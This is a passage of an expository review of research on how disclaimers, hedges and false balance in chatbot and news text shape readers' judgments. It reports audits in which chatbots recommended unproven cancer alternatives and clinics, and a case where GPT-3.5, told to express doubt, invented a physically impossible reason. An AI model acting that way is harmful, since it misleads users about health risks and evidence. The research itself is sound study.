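### Minor warnings that weaken serious ones

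Routine disclaimers can also affect the caveats around them. American rules require drug adverts to list the serious side effects and the most frequent ones, many of which are minor. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans to test whether the minor side effects change how people see the rest.

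In the first experiment, 804 people listened to a real advert for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second advert, and half heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. Those who heard the full list thought the side effects were less severe overall. They also remembered more of the serious side effects than the other group did (3.2 against 2.8 on average), so they hadn't stopped listening.

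Printed material for three other drugs produced the same pattern. People who read a one-page summary of Abilify gave its side effects an average severity rating of 5.33 when the summary listed all of them and 5.74 when it listed only the serious ones. Across the experiments, the effect averaged 0.285 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Listing the minor side effects didn't directly make the drugs more attractive, though people who thought the side effects were milder did tend to like the drug more.

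Sivanathan and Kakkar think people average the severity of the items instead of adding it up. If stroke scores 9 for severity and dry mouth scores 2, a list with only stroke scores 9, while a list with both averages 5.5. The longer list then seems less severe, even though it still includes stroke. In the last experiment, the researchers printed the serious side effects in larger, bold red type, and adding minor ones no longer made the list seem less severe.

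The averaging theory conflicts with the Cardiff experiment, where adding a weak point after a strong one raised the ratings. *The paradox of argument strength* reports both patterns. In one study, people who read a strong argument for a railway project gave it an average rating of 3.75, while those who also read three weak arguments gave it 3.47. In a companion study on another topic, weak arguments helped. Adding weak arguments therefore risks diluting a strong one, but doesn't always do so.

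Suppose a chatbot warns someone on blood thinners that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding, then adds that everyone is different and that this isn't medical advice. If dilution occurs, the two routine disclaimers will make the bleeding seem less serious, and the reader will underestimate a real risk. In the worked example, the reader instead takes an empty caveat too seriously.

### Credit for claims without a warning

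Warnings also change how people see the items that don't have them. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began to mark some false news stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports that readers may assume an unmarked story has passed a check. Fact-checkers can't check every story, so many false ones go unmarked and look more credible as a result.

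In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no marks, and the other saw a "disputed" mark on half of the false headlines. The first group gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second group gave them 0.187 when they were marked and 0.229 when they weren't. Both differences are small, perhaps because many people didn't notice the mark. When the researchers asked some of the second group what a missing mark meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

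The second study used a more visible warning, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Everyone saw 16 true headlines and 16 false ones. Without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When 12 of the 16 false headlines were stamped, the figure fell to 16.1% for those 12 but rose to 36.2% for the four unstamped ones.

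These readers made a sound inference. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, so a missing stamp raised the chance that a headline was true from 50% to 80%. But the inference also made the four false headlines without a stamp seem more credible. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the true headlines, which left four true and four false headlines without a stamp. A missing stamp therefore no longer indicated whether a headline was true, and the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

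A chatbot that adds caveats to only some of its weak claims may make the others seem better supported than they are. Using fewer disclaimers doesn't solve this by itself, because readers still have to guess whether a claim without one is well supported. The chatbot can say outright when a finding is well established, which is the equivalent of the "TRUE" stamp.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

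Chatbots have become much less likely to state that they aren't licensed professionals and can't replace medical advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) compiled 500 medical questions like those people type into search engines, put each one to a range of models three times, and counted these disclaimers.

| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
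|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025, so the table compares older and newer models rather than what users saw in each year. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 models were GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The count also excluded sentences such as "I suggest you consult your physician". This was reasonable, since such advice isn't about the model's own limits. But the most familiar routine disclaimer could therefore have become more common over the same period without affecting the results.

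For medical images, Sharma and colleagues reported a similar fall in disclaimers, from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their own results, which give a simple average of about 10% over the four 2025 models. Disclaimers on images had nearly disappeared from three of those models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still added one for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images.

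Readers probably lost little information when the older disclaimers on text questions became less common, because those disclaimers seem to have depended mostly on the topic, which readers already knew. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Better evidence on drug interactions, or less danger from a mistake about them, is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

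The disclaimers on images were more informative. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 34% of mammograms overall, but to 52% of those in the most suspicious of five categories. Each category had 100 mammograms, so the average for the other four was about 29.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A disclaimer therefore raised the chance that an image was in the most suspicious category from 20% to 31%. A patient would still have been much better off with a clear statement that the image looked suspicious.

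Models that interpreted the images more accurately also included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so a missing disclaimer was to some extent a sign of a better model. But newer models tend to be more accurate anyway, and comparing models can't show whether any one of them added disclaimers mainly to the answers it was likely to get wrong. The researchers also didn't grade the evidence behind each answer, which is needed to calculate the ratio in the worked example.

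When only 1% of answers carry a disclaimer, the absence of one is almost no evidence that a claim is well supported. Even if a model put every one of its disclaimers on weak claims, a plain answer would raise the chance of strong evidence only from 50% to 50.5%. People who remember the older chatbots may wrongly take a plain answer as a sign that someone has checked it.

### Reasons to keep disclaimers

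The likelihood ratio measures only how much a disclaimer reveals about the evidence, but disclaimers may have a different purpose. For Sharma and colleagues, that purpose is safety. Chatbots write fluently and can sound authoritative even when they are wrong, so people may mistake their answers for advice that a clinician has approved, and delay treatment. A reminder to see a doctor could prevent this even if it appeared in every answer and so gave readers no information about the strength of the evidence. A company may also want to be able to show a court that it warned its users.

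Another argument for routine disclaimers is honesty. A chatbot isn't a doctor, and usually no doctor has read its answer. Users who don't realise this lack important information, even when the evidence for the answer is good.

These are good reasons to include disclaimers, but the disclaimers don't have to be vague. "No doctor has checked this answer, but the evidence on this question is strong" is just as honest as "this is not medical advice" and much harder to misunderstand. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is and how easily the user could misread the answer. The adaptation is the important part for readers, because an identical sentence in every answer has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they can't use it to judge how strong the evidence is.

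Removing a caveat that accurately describes the evidence is much harder to defend, as the American white paper on Iraq showed. Britain published a similar dossier in September 2002. According to van der Bles and colleagues, an official inquiry later called the dossier's failure to make the limits of the intelligence clear "a serious weakness".

Many scientists and officials worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, about 1.48 million. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and some also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

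Combining the four experiments gave these changes in trust, in standard deviations:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Range of numbers | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Adding a range reduced readers' trust in the number very little, but adding a sentence saying the number was uncertain reduced it a good deal more. Some loss of trust is reasonable, according to the paper, because readers who had assumed the figure was exact now know it isn't. The shortest hedges had no such effect, and people who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the number was just as certain as people who read "116,000".

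The team then put a range in a live BBC News website article on unemployment and surveyed 1,531 readers. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics in a study of 10,519 people. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

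These results are encouraging for a chatbot that has a real range to report. They are less relevant to routine disclaimers, which give no range and resemble the verbal statement of uncertainty that reduced trust more. The experiments also tested uncertainty about a number, not doubts about the quality of the studies behind it.

The second experiment also varied how much uncertainty the text expressed. The number could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower, and the ranges were narrower or wider to match. People trusted the figure a little more with the mildest version than with the middle one, but the three versions made no clear difference to how uncertain they thought it was. They seem to have noticed the caveat without paying much attention to its size. If readers treat a chatbot's answers the same way, even a mild caveat on a well-established finding could create almost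 as much doubt as a serious one.

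## Balancing clauses and false balance

A balancing clause can create doubt even in a sentence that contains no hedge. Most readers will take "Many doctors recommend the treatment, while others advise against it" to mean that the medical profession is split. The sentence would still be true if 9,990 doctors recommended the treatment and ten advised against it.

One reason is that readers tend to assume a writer gives each point roughly the space it deserves. In the MMR example, the reply with the balancing clause has 18 words on the finding and 33 on the doubts.

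The order of clauses also matters, because the part after "but" sounds like the writer's real point. "The vaccine is safe, but a few doctors disagree" gives the disagreement more emphasis than "A few doctors disagree, but the vaccine is safe", although both report the same two facts. A chatbot that answers first and qualifies afterwards gives the doubt this emphasis every time.

Parallel grammar can also make unequal evidence look equal, as in "some studies found no link, and others found one". For MMR and autism, "some studies" would cover more than a million children, while "others" might be one retracted paper about 12 children. A program that counts hedges would not flag any of these sentences.

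### Two sides in the news

Most research on false balance concerns journalism, where reporters often quote one person from each side to show that they are impartial. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They examined 636 articles, according to Space Daily. The Indypendent's *Warmed Over Facts* (2007) reports that about 53% gave roughly equal attention to "both sides", although scientists largely agreed that human activity was contributing to the warming.

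People sometimes exaggerate this result. Grimes (2019) cites the study in *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay against false balance, but writes that "almost all" articles in leading American media gave climate change deniers equal coverage, which nearly doubles the study's figure.

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated information. People who read the balanced version were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. They may well have been less certain because they thought experts disagreed.

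Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured the size of such an effect for climate change. They asked 714 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The usual estimate is 97%. Before answering, four of the five groups read a mock news article in which some scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and others rejected it. Some of these people had first read about the 97% figure, some had read a warning about how the tobacco industry staged fake debates to confuse the public, and some had read both.

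| What people read | Average estimate of agreement | Distance from 97% |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% | −28.1 |
| Balanced article | 63.5% | −33.5 |
| Warning, then the article | 70.0% | −27.0 |
| 97% figure, then the article | 86.1% | −10.9 |
| 97% figure and warning, then the article | 83.9% | −13.1 |

The last column shows a distortion, though only of expert agreement, which is one part of the weight of evidence. The balanced article lowered the average estimate of that agreement by 5.4 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. It had no statistically clear effect on whether people accepted that humans are warming the climate, or on their support for climate policies.

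People's existing error was about five times as large as the error the article added. So a chatbot that leaves out the contrarians but never mentions how much scientists agree would probably leave most of the misunderstanding uncorrected.

The 5.4-point drop may not be an effect of balance. The comparison group read no article, so the contrarians' arguments could have caused the drop regardless of how much of the article they filled.

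The psychologist Derek Koehler came closer to isolating the effect of balance in a set of 2016 experiments. All participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and they distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel was nearly unanimous and issues on which it was divided. They didn't fully correct for the one-against-one comments, even though they had the count in front of them.

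Disagreement seems to affect readers more than other kinds of uncertainty. In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that apparent disagreement among experts mostly had negative effects, such as lower belief or trust, while technical uncertainty, such as an error range, mostly had no effect or a positive one. This fits the finding that giving a statistic with a range of numbers hardly reduces trust in it.

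A likely explanation is that a range shows roughly how far the figure could be wrong, whereas two experts who contradict each other give the reader no such limit. Someone who can't judge their arguments may reasonably settle on a position halfway between them. If a chatbot writes "some researchers believe a small increase is still possible" instead of reporting Cochrane's interval for autism after MMR vaccination, it presents an error range as a dispute between people.

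### Weight-of-evidence reporting

The usual alternative to false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists still mention a minority view but show how much evidence supports it. Boyce Rensberger, whom Grimes quotes, described it as "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". It isn't obvious how to do this, and one natural method seems not to work.

In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested several methods in three experiments with 887 people, mostly students at German universities. Participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion in which vaccine deniers questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of health authorities.

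The researchers varied three things:

- Numbers: the panel had either three scientific advocates and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier.
- Rebuttal: the advocates either answered the denial or stayed silent.
- Warning: in the second and third experiments, half the participants first read an explanation of false balance, and the others read a text about data protection.

In every experiment the discussion made people less favourable to the vaccine and less willing to have it. The table shows how much each method affected the size of that change. The figures are partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a method explains after setting aside the other factors. Each cell gives the figure from the second experiment (390 people), followed by the figure from the third (396 people).

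| Outcome | Five advocates to one denier | Warning | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the vaccination | 0.1%, 0.5% | 1.9%, 0.3% | 5.9%, 11.6% |
| Intention to get vaccinated | under 0.1%, 0.6% | 3.7%, 1.8% | 7.8%, 12.9% |
| Confidence in the vaccination | 0.4%, 0.2% | 2.7%, 2.2% | 10.8%, 15.4% |

Outnumbering the deniers with advocates made no reliable difference, although at least 80% of the participants could recall exactly how many advocates had been there. In the first experiment, with 101 students, there was some sign that numbers might help when an advocate answered the denier, but it disappeared in the two larger experiments. The warning did help, although its 0.3% effect on attitudes in the last experiment could easily be chance. It left people to judge for themselves whether the discussion they were about to watch was unbalanced. A direct rebuttal had a much larger effect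 than either the warning or outnumbering the deniers.

Having five guests against one had no effect, although the 97% figure worked well in the climate experiment. The reason may be that 97% describes the whole field, while a television producer chooses the guests, so their number is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. Schmid and colleagues also kept the arguments the same in both versions of the panel, so their results don't show what would happen if the deniers got less time to speak, which is closer to what a chatbot does when it shortens a balancing clause.

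In experiments on climate change published in 2021, Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that presenting two opposed views as equally valid lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. Reminding people of the consensus reduced the effect, which also supports including a statement about the field as a whole.

These results suggest that listing health agencies is a poor way for a chatbot to offset a balancing clause, because the list resembles the five guests. The chatbot would probably do better to say that experts overwhelmingly agree and to put the rebuttal inside the clause: "A 1998 paper proposed a link, but it described only 12 children and had no proper comparison group, and the journal later retracted it." This keeps information a worried parent may already have heard and explains why it counts for so little. However, none of these experiments tested chatbot answers, and Koehler's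 results suggest that even good information about expert opinion won't remove the whole effect.

### False balance in chatbot answers

In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, researchers looked for false balance in health answers from five chatbots. They asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, with ten on each of cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and another 20% were highly problematic. Answers counted as problematic if they could plausibly lead an ordinary user without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

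HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* describes a study in which researchers scored chatbots' answers for accuracy and completeness, and looked particularly at whether the answers balanced scientific and unscientific claims regardless of the evidence. When the researchers asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often said that the alternatives were unproven, but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some directed users to clinics that offer them. The word "unproven" was accurate, but the suggestions that followed implied that these options were worth considering.

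The half of the answers rated "problematic" were not necessarily all falsely balanced, because that category also covers errors and omissions. The answers also sounded certain and contained few caveats or disclaimers, so a developer who checked only for excessive hedging would have found little to fix.

The form of the question mattered a lot. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. A list has the same weakness as parallel grammar, because each item gets its own line and often about the same number of words, whether or not any evidence supports it.

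Two features of the audit limit what it shows about chatbots today. The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. They also ran the tests in February 2025, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2 among the versions tested, both long out of date.

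The results in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) are more reassuring about the common worry that a chatbot will retreat from settled science to "there are two sides" when a user sounds doubtful. Cheon tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The imagined user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The main measure was how often the 135,000 answers contained phrases that assert a consensus, hedge, or set up a false balance.

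None of the models turned to false balance in response to scepticism. On climate change, strong scepticism made Llama assert the consensus almost three times as often, while its hedges and false-balance phrases did not reliably increase. A judge comparing pairs of Llama's answers to the same question rated the reply to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of cases. Qwen also asserted the consensus more, but in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed.

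Vaccines were an exception for one model, Llama, whose assertion score for correcting myths under scepticism rose by 0.133 on climate but fell by 0.050 on vaccines. After five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama's average firmness had hardly changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but it had fallen by 0.38 on questions of fact and risen by 0.50 on myths. That part of the study used only a modest number of questions, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

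Cheon also doubts that Mistral's steadiness is a strength. A simple classifier using only a model's internal activity could always tell a neutral user from a strongly sceptical one in Llama and Qwen, but its accuracy in Mistral was 72%. Mistral may have kept to its position because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubts.

Counting phrases is a weak way to detect false balance, because the space given to each side and the order in which they appear can produce it without any telltale phrase. The study also had a judge rate each answer for false balance from 0 to 3, and the ratings stayed near zero whatever the user's attitude. These ratings are better evidence than the phrase counts, although the scale was too coarse to pick up small changes.

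The audit and the scepticism study don't necessarily conflict. The scientific consensus on climate change, vaccines and evolution is well known, and a model's training data probably contain thousands of rebuttals of the common myths. The chatbots in the audit did comparatively well on vaccines and cancer. They did worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, where fewer people have written such rebuttals. So false balance may be more likely when a user asks for a list of options on a less familiar topic than when a user openly disputes a well-known fact. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the newest large models might behave differently from those in either study.

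### Questions of fact and questions of value

Some questions have two sides that deserve similar room. Grimes thinks it is generally sensible to treat opposing views as equally worthy in politics and matters of opinion, and objects only when journalists do the same with scientific findings. Whether the MMR vaccine causes autism is an empirical question. Whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children is partly a question of value, because it sets a family's freedom to choose against the safety of other children, and no study can determine how much each should count. "Others think parents should decide" is therefore a fair clause in an answer about school policy, but it would be misleading in an answer about whether the vaccine causes autism.

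The climate research shows how easily the two kinds of question are confused. Besides the 53% figure, Boykoff and Boykoff found that 78% of articles were balanced on what to do about global warming, according to ScienceBlog. The options ranged from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. The Boykoffs treated this balance as a second case of bias. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they confused what the science says with what ought to be done, though it accepts that they found a real problem in how journalists described the science.

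The objection seems right. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given level of emissions will cause. Their expertise doesn't settle whether governments should use taxes, bans or voluntary agreements, because people also disagree about costs, fairness and freedom. An article that quotes both sides on a carbon tax may describe that disagreement accurately.

Many questions people ask chatbots combine matters of fact with matters of value. "Should my country ban petrol cars?" depends on how far a ban would cut emissions and on who should bear the cost. A good answer can report the evidence on emissions according to its weight, including any real disagreement, and then set out the competing views on who should bear the cost side by side. A single "however" that covers both parts makes the measurable effect on emissions look like a matter of opinion.

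### A test that gives credit for "however"

AI companies have reasons to train models to include opposing views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of political even-handedness that uses paired prompts. Each pair asks for help with the same topic from opposite political positions, for example with one request that favours the Democrats' healthcare policies and another that favours the Republicans'. There were 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that ranged from persuasive essays to evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

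- Even-handedness: whether both requests get equally helpful answers, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side through qualifications, caveats or uncertainty, including "however" and "although" statements.
- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

Four of the six models scored between 94% and 97% on even-handedness, the main measure, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The models acknowledged the other side less often. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Newer models have since replaced these.

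Giving a model credit for "however" makes sense in a persuasive essay on healthcare, because the reader learns that the essay is one-sided and that reasonable people disagree. The same credit could reward distortion when the topic is political but the evidence is lopsided. Suppose one user asks a model to evaluate the evidence that childhood vaccines cause autism, and another asks about the evidence that they don't. Accurate answers would present evidence of very different strength, and the even-handedness measure, taken literally, counts that difference as a fault. If the model added "however, some researchers remain unconvinced" to the second answer, it would get credit for acknowledging an opposing perspective.

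In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic asks for several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and for factual accuracy on every topic. OpenAI's published rules likewise require its models to give attention in proportion to the evidence. But the opposing-perspectives score measures only whether an answer includes a balancing clause, not whether the clause is warranted. The gap between 46% and 35% therefore doesn't show which Claude model describes disagreements more accurately. The higher-scoring model might be adding fair clauses about values, or unfounded ones about facts.

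One remedy would be to sort the topics before scoring. A balancing clause would earn credit when a question depends on values or the evidence is divided, and lose credit when the evidence clearly favours one side. This would make grading harder, because the grader would have to judge the evidence on each topic as well as spot the clause. Graders already agreed less about opposing perspectives than about anything else in the test. The scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the models correlated at 0.76 on this measure, compared with 0.82 for refusals and 0.86 for even-handedness.

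## Experiments on readers of hedged AI answers

Several research teams have tested how people react to hedges in answers from a language model, or in imitations of such answers.

### Two early experiments

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Everyone could look things up, and three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, choosing four that were right and four that were wrong. The first of the three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the second, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

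| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half of the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half of the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically clear effect. The researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right. They helped anyway, probably because they made people more careful with all the answers. People who saw first-person hedges did about as well on answers without a hedge (73.6% correct) as on answers with one (75.7%).

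Extra care pays off when the AI is wrong half the time. With a more accurate system, the same hedges could do harm. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, a gain of 8.4 points, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, a loss of 3.0 points. Randomly placed hedges then help only if

share of wrong answers > loss / (gain + loss)

which is 3.0/11.4, or about 26%. The impersonal hedges had larger effects in both directions (a gain of 15.2 points and a loss of 11.7), and would help only if the system was wrong more than about 43% of the time. These thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis and assume that people would react in the same way to a better system.

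Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people in the two hedged groups why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Of those who saw impersonal hedges, 51.5% attributed it to conflicting or unreliable information or to a hard question, and 7.4% to the AI's own limitations. Of those who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure", 41.3% attributed it to the information or the question, and 20.7% to the AI's limitations. So the wording helps readers distinguish doubt about the evidence from doubt about the model, but not by much. A few people suspected that the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

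The other early experiment tested how people treat an answer with no hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 Americans trivia questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the first few words of an AI's reply. People then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it opened with something like "I'm certain it's", and about 10% of the time when it opened with a hedge. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often as on the confident ones.

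A plain answer therefore sounds confident. That suits the question about MMR and autism, but a plain answer about a supplement tested in one small trial will probably sound just as confident.

In a second part of the study, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds for points and saw after each round whether they had chosen well. In one group, the AI hedged only its wrong answers, and people made the right choice 97% of the time. In another, the AI needlessly hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds. People chose correctly 66% of the time in those rounds and 98% of the time once the hedges were accurate. In the last group, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers. People did better than the second group at first, choosing correctly 76% of the time, but improved to only 86% in the later rounds.

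Needless hedges may therefore be easier to recover from than false confidence. But these players got the correct answer after every round, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a vaccine may never find out whether its hedges were justified. The groups were also small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out careless ones.

### What the model knows and what the reader thinks it knows

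A model often has some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of that information reaches the reader. They measured the models' confidence by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, then showed the models' explanations to 301 Americans, who estimated the chance that each answer was right. The three models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions.

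The researchers scored the models and the readers in two ways. The first score is calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |average confidenceₘ − share correctₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. The second score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

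When readers saw the models' usual explanations, they did worse than the models on both measures. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, while the readers scored about 0.6, only a little better than guessing. On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were right much more often than they were.

In a second experiment, the models' answers stated one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"), either in a single sentence, with a short explanation or with a long one. A typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words. Each step down in stated confidence lowered readers' own confidence. But readers also trusted longer answers more, although long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence. A chatbot that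 writes several paragraphs in support of a weak claim may therefore make the evidence seem stronger, even if the paragraphs add none.

In one of the examples, the instruction to sound unsure also led the model to invent a reason for doubt. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some readers may have lost confidence because of ungrounded qualifications like this one, not just because of the words "not sure".

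Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, to simulate a model that hedges only when its confidence is low. For all three models, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, probably because most knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

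### How tone changes belief and scrutiny

Whether people accept an answer says little about how far it moved them. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, therefore measured belief on a scale. They asked 304 Americans to move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion. People then read an AI response and set the slider again. The measure was

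belief shift = *a* × (rating after − rating before)

where *a* is +1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. The responses varied in detail and in tone. Some contained hedges, some contained words like "undoubtedly", and some contained neither.

| Tone of the response | Average shift towards the AI | Cases in which people moved away from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
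| Plain | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

The last figure follows from the paper's counts. Its text gives 45.1%, which doesn't fit them.

Plain responses changed people's beliefs the most, which agrees with the finding that readers treat a plain answer as a confident one. Emphasis did not increase the effect and may have put some people off. Responses with more facts, sources and figures shifted beliefs by about 4 more points.

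The AI was always right on the factual claims, so every hedge on them made a true answer sound doubtful. In one example, it named the host of the 2016 Olympics with "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" and cited an encyclopedia. The averages in the table combine facts with opinions, so they don't show how much the hedges reduced belief in true answers. Some of the movement away from the AI's position came from misunderstanding. People misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases, and in three-quarters of those cases they moved away from its actual position.

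Tone can also affect how closely people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also changed a few words to make the tone hedged, neutral or confident. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated how far they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

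People's odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with a confident tone than with a neutral one. If half of readers would report an error with a neutral tone, about 38% would with a confident one. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so a survey that measured only those would have missed the effect. The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so the confident tone may have made people less willing to report an error whether or not there was one.

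People reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 16% of the cases that had none. If readers are this poor at noticing a missing step, they probably won't often notice a missing caveat either.

### Hedges in the right and the wrong place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is the clearest test of hedge placement. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which of 24 similar pieces to place, without seeing what the AI does. An instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" might fit two of them. The 210 British participants took the place of the person giving instructions. They rated how likely the AI was to have chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded, and said whether they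 would accept the move. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen correctly in only about 36% of the moves.

| What people saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 50.2% | 60.1% |
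| The original message and a view of the board | 30.1% | 64.8% |

The original messages did not help people spot mistakes. Messages that described the piece helped a good deal, even without a hedge, because people could compare the description with the instruction. A chatbot does something similar when it says a study had 12 participants instead of calling the findings "preliminary".

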